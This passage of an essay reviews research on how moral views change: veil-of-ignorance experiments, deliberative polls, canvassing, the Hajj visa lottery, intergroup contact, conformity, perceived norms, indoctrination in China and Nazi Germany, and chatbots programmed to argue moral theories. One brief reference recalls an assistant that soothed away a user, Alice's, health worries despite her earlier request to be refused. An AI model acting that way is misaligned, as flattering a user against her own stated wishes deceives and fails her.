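Other experiments give people a way to think about a question without telling them what to conclude. The most common method is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose the principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied the idea to particular dilemmas. In one, which the news site Ladders describes, a decision-maker can take oxygen from one person to benefit nine others. Participants first said what they would want if they didn't know which of the ten people they would be. If they were equally likely to be any of them, they would have a nine in ten chance of benefiting from moving the oxygen. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and favoured moving the oxygen more often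 than people who hadn't done the exercise.

Huang and colleagues found similar effects on a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and on a policy question about self-driving cars. They also ruled out some other explanations, including that participants had become used to thinking about probabilities or other people's perspectives. During the pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). Older participants generally opposed this, but those who had first imagined not knowing their own age tended to support it.

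The exercise makes it harder to favour oneself, but it isn't neutral. Giving everyone an equal chance of being any of the patients assumes that the number of people saved should matter. A person who thinks that a doctor may never take a patient's oxygen, however many others need it, could reply that the veil hides the most important fact, that the oxygen is already keeping someone alive.

These experiments measured judgments soon after the exercise, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. They compared people who had done the exercise with people who hadn't, without recording anyone's earlier answer to the same dilemma, so participants had no recorded change in their own judgments to approve or regret.

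*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) came closer to asking people about endorsement. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, where some positions were much better than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should follow a rule of helping the worst-off players or one of maximising the group's total harvest. In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often. The exception was a small study that labelled the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the wording may partly explain the difference.

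After the game, the researchers gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their rule but would now lose by it. In the largest test of this, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that rule, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Part of this gap could arise because those who knew their position and now stood to lose had been badly placed when they chose, so many had probably picked the rule out of self-interest and then dropped it for the same reason. The test also doesn't measure whether people approve of how they came to make their choice, only whether they keep it when it works against them.

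The veil of ignorance made people favour the greatest total benefit in the oxygen dilemma but the worst-off in the harvesting game. If an AI system used the veil to work out what someone would think on reflection, its answers would therefore depend on how it framed the question.

### A weekend of deliberation

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. For *America in One Room*, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants read balanced briefings, talked in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The groups didn't have to reach a consensus and everyone answered the surveys in confidence, which reduced the pressure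 to go along with the others. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

Participants rated 47 policy proposals, of which 26 had sharply divided Republicans from Democrats. By Sunday the parties had moved closer together on 20 of the 26, and some changes were as large as 40 percentage points. The average participant moved right on the economy and left on immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy, while the comparison group hardly changed.

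Most of this change didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later, during an election campaign. Participants had moved a long way back towards their original policy views, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from changes in the comparison group. This seems to fit the settled dispositions model from the panel studies, with the weekend as an unusually strong temporary influence. The students who ate less meat may have found their change easier to sustain, because a new lunch habit can reinforce itself in a way that an opinion about immigration policy does not.

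Some other effects lasted longer. After ten months, participants knew more than the comparison group about which party controlled each house of Congress, and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. A year after the weekend, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the comparison group. The reason for this gap is unclear. The researchers' analysis traced only about 2 percentage points of extra support for Biden to changes in policy views over the weekend, and about 6 points among people with middling views.

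Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to earlier policy views doesn't undermine the poll, since its purpose is to learn what people think just after weighing the arguments. An AI system acting for one of these voters over the following year would have a harder task, because it would have to choose between the opinion she gave on Sunday, after hearing both sides, and the one she holds in July. Showing her both and asking which she stands by would help. Participants evaluated the event before they left Dallas, but Fishkin and colleagues don't report asking them whether they approved of having changed their minds, or of having changed them back.

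## How does experience change moral views?

Parents, emigrants and people with friends of another religion often hold different moral views from people without those experiences. The experience may be the cause, but people choose most of their experiences, and their existing views influence the choice. A Christian who already likes his Muslim neighbours is more likely to play football with them. To measure the effect of an experience, researchers need one group to have it and another to miss it for reasons unrelated to their views. They have compared such groups using canvassing campaigns, a visa lottery and an amateur football league.

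### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination. Campaigners for gay and transgender rights feared a backlash, so they sent canvassers to talk to voters at home. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested these conversations, which lasted about ten minutes, in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Canvassers asked voters to explain their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when others had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to consider how that experience might resemble what transgender people go through.

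Only people who open the door can have such a conversation, and they may be friendlier or less busy than people who don't. So canvassers also visited a randomly chosen comparison group to talk about recycling, and Broockman and Kalla compared only the people in each group who had opened the door, 501 in all. They disguised the follow-up surveys as a general university poll, so voters had little reason to try to please the canvassers.

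Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly than voters who had talked about recycling did. The ratings used a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The voters who had talked about transgender people were still more accepting three months later.

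In the first two surveys, the groups supported the ordinance itself equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", and they registered this suspicion before adding a definition to the third survey. With the definition, the treated voters were 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3. An attack advertisement then lowered support in both groups, but the gap remained.

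Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, ran three experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. The first, conducted before the 2018 midterm elections, was about unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers used the same arguments and corrected the same misconceptions with two groups of voters. With one group, they also exchanged stories: they asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and talked about immigrants they themselves knew. The conversations without stories had no detectable effect. Conversations that included the stories improved attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across surveys that ended about four and a half months later.

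That is a small change, which would put the average treated voter above about 53% of the comparison group. It is an average over everyone who came to the door, including people who ended the conversation at once. The estimate for those who actually began it is 0.12. Voters who heard and told stories strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, versus 29% in the comparison group.

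The meat-ethics classes may have succeeded where the arguments to voters failed partly because the class discussions lasted 50 minutes, while voters in the arguments-only group talked for about five minutes with a stranger who had come to persuade them. Many voters had probably also made up their minds about immigration long before. The conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes, so the extra time could explain some of their advantage, although in the second experiment a longer conversation worked no better than a shorter one.

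That second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, also casts doubt on the importance of voters' own memories. Some canvassers only showed and discussed a video in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. This had about the same effect (0.08) as the video combined with the voter's and canvasser's own stories. In a later study that tried to separate the effects of the different ingredients, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman credit "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of people in the other group. If that is right, the conversations work mainly by giving voters a little of someone else's experience.

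At the end of each conversation, canvassers asked voters whether it had changed their minds, but not whether they were glad of the change. Researchers couldn't ask that in the disguised surveys either. A voter who felt warmer towards immigrants in the new year may not have known that a conversation in September was the reason.

### A lottery for Mecca

The Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, lasts five days, but most of the Pakistani pilgrims in one survey spent 40 days worshipping in Mecca and Medina. Comparing pilgrims with other Muslims would reveal little about the pilgrimage's effects, because someone who saves for years to go is probably already more devout. Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009), in *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, avoided this problem by using the lottery through which Pakistan allocated most of its government visas for the 2006 Hajj. About 135,000 people entered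 and 59% won. The researchers' team interviewed 1,605 winners and losers five to eight months after the pilgrimage.

Among those interviewed, 99% of winners went, but so did 11% of losers, who found another way to get a visa. A simple comparison of winners and losers therefore understates the effect of going. The basic correction is:

effect of going = (winners' average − losers' average) / (0.99 − 0.11)

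If 54.4% of lottery winners and 50% of losers agreed with a statement, the estimated effect of going on the Hajj would be 4.4 / 0.88, or 5 percentage points. This is the effect on people whose attendance depended on the lottery, so it can't show how the Hajj would affect someone who had no wish to go.

The pilgrims came back more observant and, on most measures, more tolerant. The Hajj nearly doubled the share who regularly fasted outside Ramadan, to about 9%. It raised belief in the equality of sects, ethnic groups and religions by 0.13 standard deviations. The share who called Osama bin Laden's goals incorrect rose from 6.8% to 13.1%, and the share who thought women spiritually better than men rose from 11% to 17%. Pilgrims were also more supportive of girls' education and of women working in the professions. But they were no more likely than others to question unequal inheritance for women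 or to accept that a woman may divorce her husband.

Meeting people from elsewhere seems to have been part of the cause. Pilgrims' opinion of Indonesians, the non-Saudi foreigners they saw most, improved by 0.32 standard deviations, while their opinion of Europeans didn't change. Tolerance also tended to rise more among pilgrims in smaller parties, who probably mixed more with strangers. That comparison is weaker than the main one because the lottery didn't decide party size. Contact can't be the whole explanation, because belief in the equality of other religions rose too, and non-Muslims aren't allowed to attend the Hajj.

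Clingingsmith and colleagues also note that returned pilgrims may have the religious standing to express opinions they already held. The interviews can't rule this out because they recorded what people said, not what they did. The researchers did not survey applicants before the pilgrimage, and they interviewed 66.5% of lottery winners but only 60% of losers. This gap in response rates is probably not a serious problem, because the results held up when the researchers adjusted for differences in background and when they excluded the districts with the largest gaps.

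Pilgrims, mainly the women, also reported worse physical and emotional well-being. The journey is exhausting, but the researchers suggest that some women may also have become more aware of how women live elsewhere. If so, a woman could be less content with her life and still glad to have learned what she did. A system that measured the change by her satisfaction would count it as a loss.

### Team-mates and strangers

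After the Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, many suspected their Muslim neighbours of helping it. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues. Each team was randomly assigned additional players who were either Muslim or Christian. All the Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State.

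Christians with Muslim team-mates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train regularly with Muslims. Some of the effect on training must be friends continuing to play together, although 15% of the mixed teams had also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

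Mousa detected no change in players' behaviour or attitudes towards Muslims away from football. Players with Muslim team-mates were no more likely than others to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to bring their families to a mixed dinner. They were no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. They did agree more with a more abstract claim, that dividing Iraqis by religion and ethnicity is arbitrary.

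The contrast may exaggerate how narrow the change was. Voting for an opponent is easy, whereas the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city that the Islamic State had captured. Still, anyone who inferred a player's values from his training sessions would probably overestimate how much he had changed, because he may only have made some Muslim friends.

Football leagues and doorstep conversations are examples of intergroup contact, which psychologists have studied since the 1930s as a remedy for prejudice. Most older research only recorded that people with more contact were less prejudiced, which could be because less prejudiced people seek contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, searched for experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effect at least a day later. They found only 27, and none of those on racial or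 ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25.

The average effect was large, at 0.39 standard deviations, and 24 of 27 comparisons favoured contact. But the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished. For three experiments, including the Miami one, researchers published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a flattering result afterwards. The average effect in these three was 0.016. This is a good reason to distrust the 0.39, although an average of three quite different studies is too uncertain to show that contact has no effect.

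More recent evidence falls in between. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) covers 41 experiments with preregistered main outcomes and a total of 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.08 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move agreement with a statement from 50% to 54%. In the experiments that measured both, effects were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations larger on outcomes that included the particular people participants met than on outcomes about the group as a whole. Mousa's study is one of the 41, but others show the same pattern.

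Longer or more intense contact doesn't reliably have a larger or longer-lasting effect. Lowe describes an experiment in which the Norwegian army assigned some male recruits to share rooms with women for eight weeks. The men became more egalitarian, but six months later the difference had gone. The ten-minute doorstep conversations still had a measurable effect after months.

### Becoming a parent or moving country

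Researchers can't randomly assign parenthood, so they compare people's values before and after they become parents. *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo, 2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values such as security and tradition. Political views seem to change less. Keskintürk's comparison of life events, which included having a first child, found a typical effect close to zero.

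Such studies compare each parent with her earlier self, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as future parents having always cared more about security than others do. They don't remove the effect of differences in how people's values were already changing. Someone who is already becoming more settled may marry, buy a house and have a child as part of the same development, and the comparison will then count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of having the child.

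Anticipation also makes the effect of an experience hard to measure, because people's values can start to change before it happens. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security at 3.0 three years before her first child is born, at 3.4 while pregnant and at 3.5 a year after the birth. Researchers who start during the pregnancy will find a rise of only 0.1. If they start three years before the birth, they will find a rise of 0.5, but some of that may come from getting older, finding a partner or living through a recession. Comparing her with similar women who have children a few years later helps, though those women may already be planning for children too.

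Studies of migration have the same problems, and emigrants usually drop out of the surveys in the country they leave. In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) tried to separate selection from later change. They followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting early in the transition, which suggests that they had chosen it partly for that reason. Later adjustment was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most.

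Lönnqvist and colleagues studied people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland, starting before they left, and found that their values changed after the move. But in a follow-up, *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), they found that some of that change had reversed two years after migration. This is much as the settled dispositions model would predict, even though moving country is about as large a change of circumstances as most adults experience.

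### Choosing what one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, when she could not have learned this any other way, and also changes what she cares about most. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like but seldom changes her life, whereas having a first child can do both. According to Paul, even if a perfect experiment showed how much parenthood changes people on average, a woman would still be unable to assess the change for herself beforehand.

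Paul's target is a standard account of rational choice. For each option, a person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its value to her, and adds up the results:

expected value = sum of (probability of an outcome × its value to her)

She then picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that if the value depends on what it would be like for her to live with her own child, she can't assign that value, because she can learn what it's like only by having the child, not by thinking carefully or looking after her sister's baby.

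Even if she could learn the values, she would face a further problem. Suppose she now rates a life with a child at 4 out of 10 and a life without one at 7. If she has a child, she will come to rate them at 9 and 3. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay as they are. She will later approve of whichever life she chooses, so she can't use her later approval to decide. She can't use the formula either until she decides whether her present or her future ratings should count.

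This weakens prior endorsement as a test of whether a change is acceptable. A man who says he wouldn't mind going off meat has a fair idea of what he is agreeing to, but a woman asked to accept in advance whatever parenthood does to her values is uninformed whether she agrees or refuses. The Pakistani pilgrims are an intermediate case. They had saved for years to go, but some who hoped to become more devout may not have expected to come home with new opinions about women's careers, so their wish to go isn't clearly an endorsement of every change that followed.

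Elizabeth Harman (2015) replies in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that other people's testimony can give a person good reason to believe that an experience would be better or worse for her, even if she doesn't know what it is like. People who have never lost a leg know that losing one is worth avoiding, and someone unsure about having children can ask parents who were once like her. Paul answers that other people's reports may not fit her, and that a woman who decides such a personal matter from averages is no longer deciding it from her own point of view.

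For a woman deciding whether to have a child, testimony from similar people is imperfect evidence, but it is still evidence. Its more important weakness here is that parents who are glad they had children are judging by values that parenthood helped to form. A contented member of a sect might recommend joining with equal sincerity. She can learn from the parents' reports whether she would probably be glad afterwards, but not whether she should trust the values that would make her glad.

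Paul's own solution is for a person to ask instead whether she wants to discover what it is like to be a parent, and who she would become, whatever she turns out to think of it. She can answer that before she has a child. Some people do decide this way, but curiosity alone doesn't distinguish a good discovery from a bad one. Joining a sect would also show her something new about herself, so she would still need testimony or some general standard to decide which discoveries are worth making.

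Even when someone can't assess an outcome in advance, she can usually say how she would want to reach it. For example, she may want nobody to lie to her about parenthood or hurry her into it, and she can judge those conditions without knowing what being a parent will be like. So she can still endorse the process beforehand, even if she can't endorse the result.

Paul's argument applies only to experiences a person can't imagine, so it doesn't justify ignoring every advance refusal on the ground that the person didn't know what she was refusing. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health, had eaten fast food before and could easily picture eating it without guilt. She therefore knew what she was turning down when she asked the assistant to refuse her.

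## What do social pressure, norms and indoctrination do to moral views?

Suppose Tom starts a new job and his colleagues agree over lunch that reading a partner's private messages is fine. Tom thinks this is a betrayal, but he nods. If he later tells his sister how awful his colleagues are, the nod was compliance, meaning outward agreement that ends when the pressure does. If a year later he has left the job and reads his girlfriend's messages without a qualm, he has internalised the view, meaning he still holds it privately after the influence has ended.

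Nobody at the lunch table could tell which had happened. To find out, a researcher has to ask Tom again later and in private, where he has less reason to say what his colleagues want to hear. The delay matters because an opinion picked up from others can last a day or two and then fade. The researcher also needs to know what Tom thought before the lunch, or to compare him with similar people who ate elsewhere, because he may have held the view all along.

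### Moral dilemmas in front of a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, about a third of the answers followed the actors, and three-quarters of participants went along at least once. The right answer was obvious, so many of them probably didn't believe what they were saying. In a moral dilemma, though, a person who is unsure what is right may take other people's opinions as evidence.

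Kundu and Cummins (2013) ran a version of Asch's experiment with moral dilemmas. Participants judged the dilemmas either alone or among actors posing as fellow participants, who mostly gave the opposite of the usual verdict. Those in groups found normally acceptable actions less acceptable when the actors objected to them, and normally unacceptable actions more acceptable when the actors approved.

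*Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) compared moral norms with social norms and norms of decency, and found that people conformed even on moral norms, especially when the situation made them strongly aware of others' presence. PsyPost's *Shocking study shows how group pressure can be a very dangerous weapon* (2024) describes similar conformity on moral dilemmas when people met by video rather than in person.

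The effect of presence suggests that some of this conformity is compliance. If Tom only wanted to know what his colleagues thought, he could learn as much from a written list of their opinions as from hearing them in person. But people may also pay more attention to opinions they hear in person, and we can't tell from a judgment given in front of a group what someone will think in private.

An experiment on a much less serious subject did include a delay. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) asked Chinese students to rate how attractive people looked in photographs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, there were 280 photographs, and after each rating the student saw an invented number presented as the average rating of 200 other students. The students later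 rated the faces again, some after one day and others after three days, seven days or three months. The invented averages influenced ratings for up to three days, but not after a week.

Huang, Kendrick and Yu conclude that the students' private opinions did change for a short time, because mere compliance was unlikely to last for days. A researcher who had checked only the next day might have concluded that the students had internalised the group's view. In the terms of the panel studies, the group's opinion was a temporary influence on a settled baseline.

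Moral views may behave differently. A student who has seen 280 faces has little reason to remember what others thought of any one of them, but Tom could think about the conversation about private messages for weeks. He also eats lunch with the same people every day, and the effect of seeing a number on a screen once is a poor guide to how a year of those lunches would affect his views.

### What people think other people think

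Social pressure depends on what someone believes others approve of, which psychologists call a perceived norm. This belief can change while the person's own opinion stays the same. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck set out to measure both perceived norms and personal opinions (*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, 2017).

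The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes the experiment they began with. Some participants read an invented expert opinion that the court would very probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that it very probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought the public was more supportive, and were more supportive themselves.

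The real ruling had a different effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times, from March until four weeks after the decision. Their Behavioral Scientist article, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, reports that perceived public support rose sharply right after the ruling among both liberals and conservatives. Participants' own opinions did not reliably change.

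The surveys had no comparison group, because the whole country heard the news, so the evidence that the ruling changed perceived norms is the timing of the jump, which is fairly convincing. The evidence that it left personal attitudes alone covers only four weeks, and attitudes may take longer to change than norms. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed their own laws. But those states may have been growing more tolerant anyway, so the study can't settle whether legalization changes attitudes.

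Seven years later, the court ended the constitutional right to abortion, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues' *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* found that people's moral opposition to abortion didn't detectably change, but perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the panel. The researchers suggest this happened because people had seen extensive coverage of opposition to the ruling. If so, people learn what others think mainly from each other and the media, and less from the court.

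One belief did move towards the ruling, which concerned a ban on abortion after 15 weeks. People's average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below it, although doctors usually put this at about 23 or 24 weeks. Moral judgments often depend on factual beliefs like this one, so a mistaken one could later change someone's view of a particular case without changing her values.

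Perceived norms also affect what people say and do. After the 2015 ruling, a man might have stopped joking about gay couples at work because he thought his colleagues would no longer laugh. A system that learned his values from his conversation would wrongly record this as a change in his values.

### When hidden views come out

The economist Timur Kuran studies what happens when many people hide their views at once. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions. A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what they convey to others. Preference falsification, as in Tom's nod, means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

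Suppose ten villagers all privately think a local custom is cruel, but each will say so only when enough others already have. Two of them need to hear one other person object, and the other eight need to hear two, three, four and so on up to nine. Nobody speaks first, so the custom seems to have unanimous support. Then one of the two boldest villagers inherits some money, stops caring what the neighbours think and speaks up. The other bold villager joins her. Two objectors are enough for the third villager to object, three are enough for the fourth, and soon all ten are objecting.

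Public support has gone from 100% to zero, but no one has changed their mind about the custom. The woman who spoke first only became more willing to talk. An AI system that learned from public statements would record ten changes of moral view. It would have recorded none if it had asked each villager in private a month earlier and they had trusted it enough to answer honestly.

Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including their participants. The Hindu points out that it also explains why secret ballots can produce unexpected results. The philosopher Lomasky praises Kuran's analyses of the sudden collapse of Eastern Europe's Communist regimes and the long survival of the Indian caste system.

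The theory is easier to apply after the fact than to test. Once a regime has fallen, people have good reason to claim that they always hated it, so their later accounts are weak evidence of what they used to think. Some people who liked the old order will start hiding that, so people may be no more honest about their views under the new consensus than they were under the old one.

Hiding one's views can also affect what others sincerely believe. Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?* quotes Kuran's warning that preference falsification corrupts public discourse and therefore human knowledge. If the villagers keep quiet for thirty years, their children will grow up without hearing any objection to the custom, and may sincerely support what their parents only complied with.

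### New textbooks in China

Governments sometimes try to shape what people sincerely believe. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese authorities introduced a new high-school politics curriculum with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether it worked by surveying nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013, roughly one to four years after they had left school.

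Provinces adopted the books in different years, always starting with students who were just entering high school. Two students from the same province, one school year apart, could therefore have studied different books. Cantoni and colleagues compared such neighbouring year groups, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where the books hadn't changed. For example, suppose that average trust in officials was 3.0 in the last year group with the old books and 3.3 in the first with the new ones, while elsewhere it went from 3.1 to 3.2 between the same years. The estimated effect is:

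(3.3 − 3.0) − (3.2 − 3.1) = 0.2

The new books made students trust officials more, see China as more democratic, and become more sceptical of both free markets and unconstrained democracy. Most of these effects were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The effect on trust in local government was about 0.25, enough to put the average student with the new books above about 60% of those with the old ones. The doorstep conversations about immigrants had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations.

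Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = rise in the share who hold a view / share who would not otherwise have held it

If 60% of students would have held a view anyway and the books raised this to 63.2%, the rate is 3.2 / 40, or 8%, because only the other 40% could be persuaded. The median rate across the survey questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had a rate above 20%.

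The books didn't achieve all of the government's aims. They had no clear effect on students' national or ethnic identity or on their political activity, and students became, if anything, less inclined to put the environment first. Most of the successful changes concerned politics more than morality, and some were partly changes in factual knowledge. The word "election" appeared 120 times in the new books and twice in the old ones, and students who had used the new books knew more about local elections. The survey can't distinguish students who trust the system more because they learned true facts about it from those who absorbed slogans.

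Cantoni and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that students were only repeating what they had learned to say. Students answered privately online, and the questions looked nothing like exam questions. If the books had taught them a new approved answer about local government, their replies should have clustered around it. Instead, "3" on a five-point scale remained the most common rating, while more students chose "4". The effect was no larger among cautious students, who had the most reason to give safe answers. These checks make mere compliance unlikely, but they don't rule it out, because the same party was still in power when the students answered.

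One weakness of the sample is that only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded. When the researchers persuaded 347 non-respondents to fill in a paper version, the effects went in the same direction as in the original sample on eight of twelve measures. The results for trust in government were very similar, but those for political behaviour and for faith in ordinary voters were quite different.

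### Schooling under the Nazis

Nazi Germany is a longer and far more extreme case. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to ask whether people who grew up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than other Germans. The main sample was about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities.

Voigtländer and Voth counted someone as a committed antisemite if they gave extreme answers to all three questions about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. Only 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s met this standard. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it. The gap fell to 3.9 points when they were compared only with others born before 1950,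 so part of the larger figure reflects the greater tolerance of later generations. On a broader seven-point measure, the 1930s group averaged 0.35 points higher than everyone else, whose average was 3.15.

Existing local prejudice made the schooling more effective. In districts where antisemitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, committed antisemitism was about 4 points higher in the 1930s group. Where those parties had averaged 10% of the vote, the estimates imply it was about 8 points higher.

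Voigtländer and Voth think schools and youth organisations caused most of the excess, because differences between towns in radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership didn't predict it. But the evidence about schools is indirect. Every German child of that age lived under Nazi rule, so there is no unexposed group of the same age to compare them with. These children also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger. The link with voting before 1914 makes general hardship a less likely explanation, although prejudiced parents could have contributed as much as teachers.

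The youngest members of the group were five or six when the war ended. Alfons Heck, who later rose high in the Hitler Youth, recalled that he and other children of that age "swallowed our daily dose of nationalistic instruction as naturally as our morning milk".

### Why lasting is not enough

If Tom still approves of reading private messages a year after leaving the job, that is good evidence that he was doing more than complying, provided he is no longer under pressure to approve. In Germany, the pressure reversed after 1945, when both German states condemned Nazism. Someone who had merely gone along with those in charge would then have dropped his antisemitism, or at least hidden it from an interviewer.

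The Germans born in the 1930s pass the test for internalisation better than anyone in a conformity experiment could, because some of them still held antisemitic views more than fifty years later, in a society that officially rejected them. But persistence can't be sufficient to make a change legitimate. If it were, Nazi schooling would have been an acceptable way to form a child's opinion of Jews, and hardly anyone believes that. For the same reason, a shift in views isn't legitimate just because researchers can still detect it two weeks after a conversation with a chatbot.

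A change in views doesn't have to last to be legitimate, either. Most people would call the weekend of deliberation in Dallas a fair way to change someone's mind, yet the voters' new policy views largely faded.

The German lessons were wrong in how they taught children as well as in what they taught, although the content was certainly the worst part. Because the views are so vile, people might reject the lessons for their content alone, so a milder example is a fairer test. Suppose that a school had used the same methods, with false evidence and no dissent, to teach that people from the next valley are unusually honest. A pupil who still believed this at 70 would have lost much less than one who had learned to hate, but his teachers would still have wronged him.

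This makes it risky for an AI system to treat a person's most stable views as most truly hers. In the settled dispositions model, people form their baselines early in life, which is also when indoctrination seems to work well. A system that filtered out every temporary influence on a German pensioner might be left with the Nazi ideas he was taught at school in 1938.

### Upbringing and other welcome influences

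Treating all early, one-sided teaching as illegitimate would condemn nearly everyone's values. Parents teach a three-year-old to be honest by praising her, scolding her and telling her stories in which lying ends badly, long before she can judge whether any of this is a good reason. She hasn't agreed to it beforehand, and she has no earlier considered view that anyone could remind her of. Yet most adults whose parents taught them honesty are glad of it. Cantoni and colleagues similarly point out that their results should encourage people who want schools to teach democratic values, as well as alarm those who fear indoctrination.

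Adults can also be glad of norms they picked up without much thought. A man who moves to a city where nobody drops litter might at first use the bins to avoid dirty looks, but five years later pick up other people's rubbish in an empty street. His compliance has turned into a value, though no one gave him an argument for it. Even open coercion doesn't rule out later approval, since some patients treated in hospital against their will later say that it was right.

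The man is judging an influence by standards that it gave him, like a parent who is glad to have had children. A committed antisemite could approve of his schooling in the same way. But the man can ask his neighbours why litter matters, hear an honest answer, and go back to his old habits if it doesn't convince him, facing only a few dirty looks. A pupil in 1938 who questioned his lessons about Jews could have brought serious trouble on himself and his parents.

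## Do conversations with AI systems change moral views?

A German pupil in 1938 couldn't safely argue with his teacher, whereas anyone can argue with a chatbot or end the conversation. But the user may not know what the developer has told the chatbot to argue for. Researchers can test how much this matters by writing the instructions themselves, as two teams did in experiments from April 2026.

### Arguing from rules or from consequences

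For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) made by OpenAI. One argued from moral rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good, and the other argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot, judging each one again right after discussing it. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 again without a chatbot.

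In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two moral theories disagree about it. In the other half, a similar act would achieve too little to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. Researchers can use this contrast to calculate two scores for each person:

consequences score = share of harms rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they disagree

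rules score = share of harms rejected when the theories disagree / (1 − consequences score)

Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten harms that are wrong under both theories, and five of the ten that are wrong under only one. Her consequences score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her rules score is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83. If she then talks to the second chatbot and rejects only two of the second ten, her consequences score rises to 0.7 and her rules score falls to 0.67.

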